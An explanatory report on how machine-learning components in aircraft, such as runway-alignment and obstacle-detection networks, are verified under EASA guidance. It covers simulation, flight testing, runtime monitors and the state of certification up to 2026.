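| Flight test | Behaviour with real light, vibration, sensors and crews | Few cases, and some conditions are too dangerous to create |

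In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real component to a computer that simulates the rest of the aircraft. They can delay an image by 0.2 seconds, cut the connection to the camera or repeat the same take-off 1,000 times. If they feed images directly to the processor, they bypass the lens and sensor. They can include both by placing a screen in front of the camera, but then the screen's limited brightness and resolution affect the result.

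Closed-loop simulation matters most when the component helps to control the aircraft. Suppose an alignment system measures the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline once a second and steers to remove half of the measured distance before the next measurement. Two candidate networks are each wrong by exactly one metre every time, one always to the right and the other alternately to the right and left. They have the same average absolute error on a set of separate images, but in closed-loop simulation the first leaves the aircraft one metre off the centreline, while the second lets it swing by only a third of a metre to each side.

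Flight tests include effects that nobody thought to simulate, such as rain running across the lens. But a test team can't safely put a suitcase in front of an aircraft at take-off speed, and flights are expensive. Even 200 approaches without a miss can't support an upper limit on the miss rate lower than about 1.5%. Engineers can replay the flight recordings on the ground to test every later version of the component.

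### Justifying a simulator

EASA says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. A developer who relies on synthetic data has to show that the simulator is realistic enough for the requirement in question. To test the detection of distant objects, for example, it has to reproduce the contrast and blur of a few pixels, while the shape of the clouds may not matter. Engineers could justify it as follows:

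1. They select real recordings from across the ODD and recreate each one in the simulator, with the same runway, object, camera position and light.
2. They decide how much the component's results may differ between the real and simulated versions.
3. They run the component on both and compare the results case by case.
4. They rely on the simulator only for conditions that the comparison supports, and repeat the comparison after changing the simulator or the network.

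Comparing real and simulated results case by case matters because equal totals can be a coincidence. Suppose the network misses ten objects in 200 real recordings and ten in the simulated copies. If they are the same ten, the simulator probably reproduces whatever makes an object hard to detect. If none of them match, the real and simulated results differ in 20 of the 200 cases, and there is little reason to trust the simulator's miss rate in new conditions.

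Real test images are even more important for a network trained on simulated images. It may have learned to recognise something peculiar to the simulator, such as unnaturally sharp edges, and this would improve its results in tests that use the same simulator.

This problem arises in the hypothetical runway-alignment system studied by Paul and colleagues. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, are each connected to their own perception unit. A network in each unit estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three estimates and tells the autopilot how to steer. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and show a single runway from a Cessna 208B. Other researchers had reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple enough for a proof tool.

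The network trained on 179,327 images from four kinds of conditions and had the following errors on 26,396 test images:

| Test condition | Error (mean squared loss) |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The error is four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. But this error measure combines distance and heading, so it can't be compared with a requirement such as "within one metre of the centreline". It is also calculated on single images, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft would stay on the runway. All the images show the view from the right wing, but the design also relies on cameras in two other places. The researchers chose this example without regard to existing verification evidence, and their study is more useful for its analysis of failures.

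### Matching methods to requirements

EASA doesn't say which method to use for each kind of requirement in DA-02. The pairings below are based on what each method can show and use the runway camera as an example.

| Kind of requirement | Example | Suitable methods | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Miss at most 5% of half-metre objects at 1,000 metres | Statistical tests of the inference model, failure analysis, proofs of local stability | Miss rate with its margin of error, and a review of the misses |
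| Information security | Accept images only from the aircraft's own camera | Design review, tests with forged images | Review record and log of rejected images |
| Functional | Report the position of each object | Tests with objects at surveyed positions | Measured and expected positions |
| Functional, with a time limit | Respond within 0.6 seconds | Timing analysis, measurement on the target processor | Calculated upper limit and longest measured time |
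| Operational: monitoring | Warn when visibility is below 3,000 metres | Tests on both sides of the limit, simulation, flight tests | Share of correct warnings and their delay |
| Operational: unfamiliar inputs | Flag images unlike the training data | Tests with familiar and unfamiliar images | Share of each group flagged |
| Operational: recording | Save images and outputs for later analysis | Staged events, replay of the recordings | Recorded and replayed outputs that match |
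| Other non-functional | Allow for a second camera later | Design review, capacity analysis | Spare computing time and memory |
| Interface | Send positions in the agreed format | Hardware-in-the-loop tests with late, missing and damaged messages | Message logs checked against the specification |

Detection of unfamiliar inputs is difficult to verify because testers can use only the kinds they have thought of. A detector that flags snow and a dirty lens may still accept a runway with unusual markings. The test data are easy to prepare because, as EASA points out, the test needs no labels, only images known to be inside or outside the distribution the model learned from. At 30 images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images will raise 18 false alarms a minute, so the system has to wait for several flagged images before it reacts.

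Engineers use recordings to monitor safety in service and to investigate accidents. They can test the recorder by staging an event and replaying the saved images through the component, which should reproduce the recorded output if its weights and order of operations are fixed. The requirement also has to specify when to record. If the system saves images only when the network detects an object, it will not record the failures engineers most need to study, in which an object is present but the network detects nothing.

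### Checking that verification is complete

Two objectives, LM-16 for the trained model and IMP-12 for the finished constituent, require the developer to check the verification work itself. EASA lists these points for both:

- **Correct procedures.** A test script might count an obstacle as found if the network reports it at any time before the aircraft passes it, although the requirement says 1,000 metres. Every test could pass without anyone having verified the requirement.
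- **Correct results, with an explanation for every discrepancy.** Suppose the network and the labels disagree 30 times, and engineers find 12 wrong labels and 18 real misses. The permitted rate may allow 18 misses, but if 15 of them involve a wet runway and a low sun, the network has a weakness that the average hides.
- **A verification method for every requirement.** The method need not be a test. A design review may be enough to show that the developer could add a second camera.
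- **Performance across the ODD.** The evaluation has to cover every pair of ODD parameters.

For LM-16, the developer must also confirm that the stability tests covered the whole ODD. None of these checks can detect missing requirements.

### When the evidence falls short

A developer may be unable to verify a requirement fully, perhaps because relevant images are scarce. System engineers can then narrow the ODD, assign part of the requirement to another component such as a radar, or give the machine-learning component less authority so that its failure does less harm. If doubt remains, the developer may be able to use what EASA calls safety risk mitigation.

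Under SRM-01, the developer judges whether the evidence from learning assurance and explainability is sufficient or whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection. EASA considers an extra layer more likely to be needed for critical functions and for systems with more authority. Under SRM-02, the developer provides that protection. EASA suggests a monitor that checks the component's output, disables it if necessary and hands over to a traditional backup. Letting the crew switch the function off may also help.

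Mitigation can make up for partial learning assurance but not for a missing or incomplete safety, information-security or ethics assessment. This rule makes practical sense for safety because engineers can't design a monitor until they know from the safety assessment which failures it must catch and how quickly.

DA-10 is one of the learning-assurance objectives, so mitigation can apparently make up for incomplete verification of an allocated requirement, though presumably not for the component's failure to meet it. If tests show a miss rate of 7% against a limit of 5%, the developer has to improve the component or ask the system engineers to change the requirement.

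### Runtime monitors and their limits

A conventional monitor can be simple enough to verify by ordinary methods. For the alignment system, the monitor might compare the network's position estimate with the satellite navigation position and disconnect the network if the two differ by more than two metres three times in a row. Testers can work out the expected result for any sequence of positions. EASA also wants safety engineers to assess the monitor, which may have to be independent of the learned component.

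The benefit depends heavily on that independence. If the network makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of these errors, one landing in 100,000 has an undetected error. But if half of the errors happen in fog, where the monitor catches only 60%, about one landing in 4,900 does.

Monitors are better at catching wrong values than missed objects. A monitor can check whether the position of an obstacle reported by the runway camera is plausible, but it can catch an obstacle the camera missed only by detecting it some other way. Belcaid and colleagues plan to add monitoring to their drone detector but call it a challenge to find an independent method that doesn't use machine learning, because the task depends on interpreting images.

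A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an output. In the alignment system, each perception unit has a filter that blocks unfamiliar images, so the unit gives no answer instead of a possibly wrong one. Paul and colleagues class both the loss of steering data from all three units and dangerously misleading data as catastrophic. If snow on the runway made all three filters reject their images, the filters would replace one catastrophic failure with another. Using three units doesn't solve this, because they all film the same runway at the same time. The runway camera has a better fallback, because the crew can go back to looking out of the window.

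### Progress towards a first certification

In July 2019, EASA and Daedalean began a ten-month project on visual landing guidance, in which a neural network interprets camera images to help an aircraft land. According to Cima and colleagues, the project focused on how well networks perform on new data and mostly set aside the computers used to develop and run them. In a second project, completed in May 2021, they examined the hardware but used a different example, a system that detects other aircraft. They concluded that performance guarantees must still hold when a network moves from the development computers to the operational ones. Daedalean has also tested the landing guidance in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, as shown in a photograph in Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*. Both projects were research, and their published results do not guarantee approval.

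Published accounts don't show whether any authority had certified a learned component for aircraft by December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA was handling applications from several manufacturers and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois named runway-overrun alerting as a likely first use, followed by traffic detection.

In July 2026, EASA approved Embraer's runway-overrun alerting system for the E-Jet E2. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability, and the runway's condition. It doesn't mention machine learning, so the approval is not evidence that EASA has certified a learned component. EASA's general rules were also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported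 in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on its first proposal, so applicants still needed case-by-case agreements.

The best-documented step towards certification comes from the United States, where Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at DAL D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an Issue Paper, a document that records how the applicant can show compliance. It covers the network's design, training data and test results, and applies to several equipment standards. The FAA approves the equipment separately, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that approval.
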